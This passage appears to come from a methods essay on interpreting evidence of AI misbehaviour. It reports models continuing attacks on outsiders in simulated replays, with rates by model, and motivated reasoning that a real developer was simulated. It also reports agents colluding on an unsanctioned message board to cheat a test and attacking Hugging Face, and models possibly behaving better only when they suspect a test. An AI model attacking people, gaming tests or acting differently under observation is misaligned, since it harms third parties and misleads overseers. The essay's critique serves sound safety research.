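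The result applies to one situation, because all the runs started from the same transcript with an attack already under way. They measured whether Mythos 5 would continue an attack, not whether it would start one. The researchers had also replaced misleading words such as "persona" in the original summary, so even the runs without clarifications weren't exact repetitions of the original.

The gap between a model's answers and its actions also depended on the question. In the main comparison, six of the seven models often continued even though they said, when asked, that continuing would harm real people. When the question was whether the developer was real, the gap was clear in only three models.

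### Two explanations that remain uncertain

Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that Mythos 5 "likely engages in a form of" motivated reasoning, meaning that it favored conclusions that let it finish the task. They listed 15 bad arguments that models gave when asked whether the developer was real. Every bad argument they found favored the conclusion that the developer was simulated. For example, in 90% of its responses, Mythos 5 treated a file for an AI coding assistant as a sign of simulation, although many real programmers use such assistants.

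This pattern fits motivated reasoning, but the researchers knew that the developer was real when they made the list, and a weak argument for a true conclusion is easy to overlook. Raters could check for this by judging each argument with its conclusion removed. The researchers also suggest that training may have rewarded convenient conclusions, but they call their evidence for this relatively indirect because they lack information about how Anthropic trained the model.

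The researchers also built 100 simulated scenarios to find out whether the behavior was limited to one incident. The table shows how often each model tried to complete an attack on an outsider.

| Model | Runs | Attempted attack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% |
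| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% |

The behavior clearly wasn't limited to one run or one company. The interval for Mythos 5 is 56% to 64% if all 500 runs were independent, and 50% to 69% if the five runs of each scenario always had the same result. The upper limit for Opus 5.5 is about 1% under the first assumption and about 3% under the second.

The fall from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1 is far too large for chance, but it doesn't prove that Anthropic fixed the problem. Mythos 5's traces mentioned a possible alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as intended, in only 2% of runs. Traces from Anthropic's newer models mentioned one much more often, so their good behavior may have been a response to a suspected test. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment.

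Some of the other rates are also hard to interpret. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of its runs that the responses to its actions were fabricated, and it might act differently if it believed they were real. Three quarters of Opus 4.8's runs hit a length limit, so its rate might have been higher if the limit had been longer. Claude Opus 5 labeled all the runs, simulated the environment and was also one of the models under test. Having people or a different judge label a random sample would show how much this mattered.

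### Reading transcripts for a motive

Investigators of another incident had to rely on reading. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. Greenblatt, one of the three, reports (2026) that about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board to help each other cheat on the test, and 700 of them joined the attack.

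The investigators concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored, not stealing the answers. "Seemed" is about as strong a word as this evidence supports. The messages are useful because sending them was part of what the agents did, and an agent that asks others about the scoring is already looking for that information. But the purpose an agent gives in a message may not be why it joined.

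The number of agents doesn't make the conclusion much firmer. If all 1,200 had chosen independently, a count of 700 would give an interval of 56% to 61%. But the agents read each other's messages, so hundreds of them could have taken their stated purpose from one persuasive early post. For predicting what another group would do, the incident is closer to one observation than to 1,200.

Researchers could test the motive by repeating the task in a closed simulation, giving half of the groups a full explanation of the scoring and the other half none. If the groups with the explanation attacked far less often, that would strongly support the investigators' interpretation.

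Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI also asked the investigators to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. The web version from Redwood Research gives a longer period, starting on 26 June. Either way, readers can't use the report to judge how the agents behaved afterwards. METR does state that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

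### What to publish with an example

Dubois and colleagues advise researchers to use examples to communicate a result and to base conclusions on statistics from all the transcripts. This is right for claims about how often something happens. When the claim is only that something can happen, the example is the evidence, so researchers should publish as much of its transcript as they safely can, including all the help people gave the model.

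A hand review that supports more than an existence claim should report:

- the population, meaning the model version, settings and kinds of task that the claim covers;
- the rule for selecting answers, preferably registered in advance, as in the legal audit;
- every count with its denominator, keeping runs separate from instances within a run;
- a 95% interval that allows for repeated runs of the same prompt;
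- the codebook, including the borderline cases;
- the number of raters, their qualifications, and whether they knew which system they were rating and what result the researchers expected;
- the full table of agreement between raters;
- all the examples, or a random selection.

The same applies when an LLM judge does the labeling. In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025) had three small models judge the same medical answers, and their average kappa was only 0.118. One judge found that a chatbot recommended seeing a doctor more often when the patient's message lacked detail, while another found the opposite. Both differences were statistically significant, so a study using only one of these two judges would have reported a significant result whose direction depended on the judge.

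Random examples help readers check the labels. Järviniemi and colleagues say they chose many of the excerpts in their main text from a few random ones, picking for clarity, and they print randomly selected examples of the bad arguments in an appendix. A random selection should also include some responses that the judge didn't flag.

Someone reading the Mythos 5 results could easily write, "Mythos 5 knowingly attacks real people, but Anthropic has fixed this in its newer models." Making this claim fit the evidence takes three steps.

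1. Remove the unproved state of mind and the unproved cause: "Mythos 5 sometimes attacks people whom it describes as real when asked, and newer Anthropic models do this less in tests."
2. Limit the claim to one experiment and give the count: "In simulated replays of one incident, Mythos 5 continued its attack in all 25 runs in which its summary contained 16 clarifications about the target and the internet. When asked separately, it usually said that continuing would harm a real person."
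3. Add the uncertainty, the label's definition and the limits: "In simulated replays of one incident, Mythos 5 continued its attack in 25 of 25 runs with 16 clarifications (95% interval 87% to 100%). Claude Opus 5 assigned the labels and counted completed attacks, attempts and preparations. When asked separately, Mythos 5 usually said that continuing would harm a real person. All runs began partway through the same attack, so the rate doesn't apply to other tasks."
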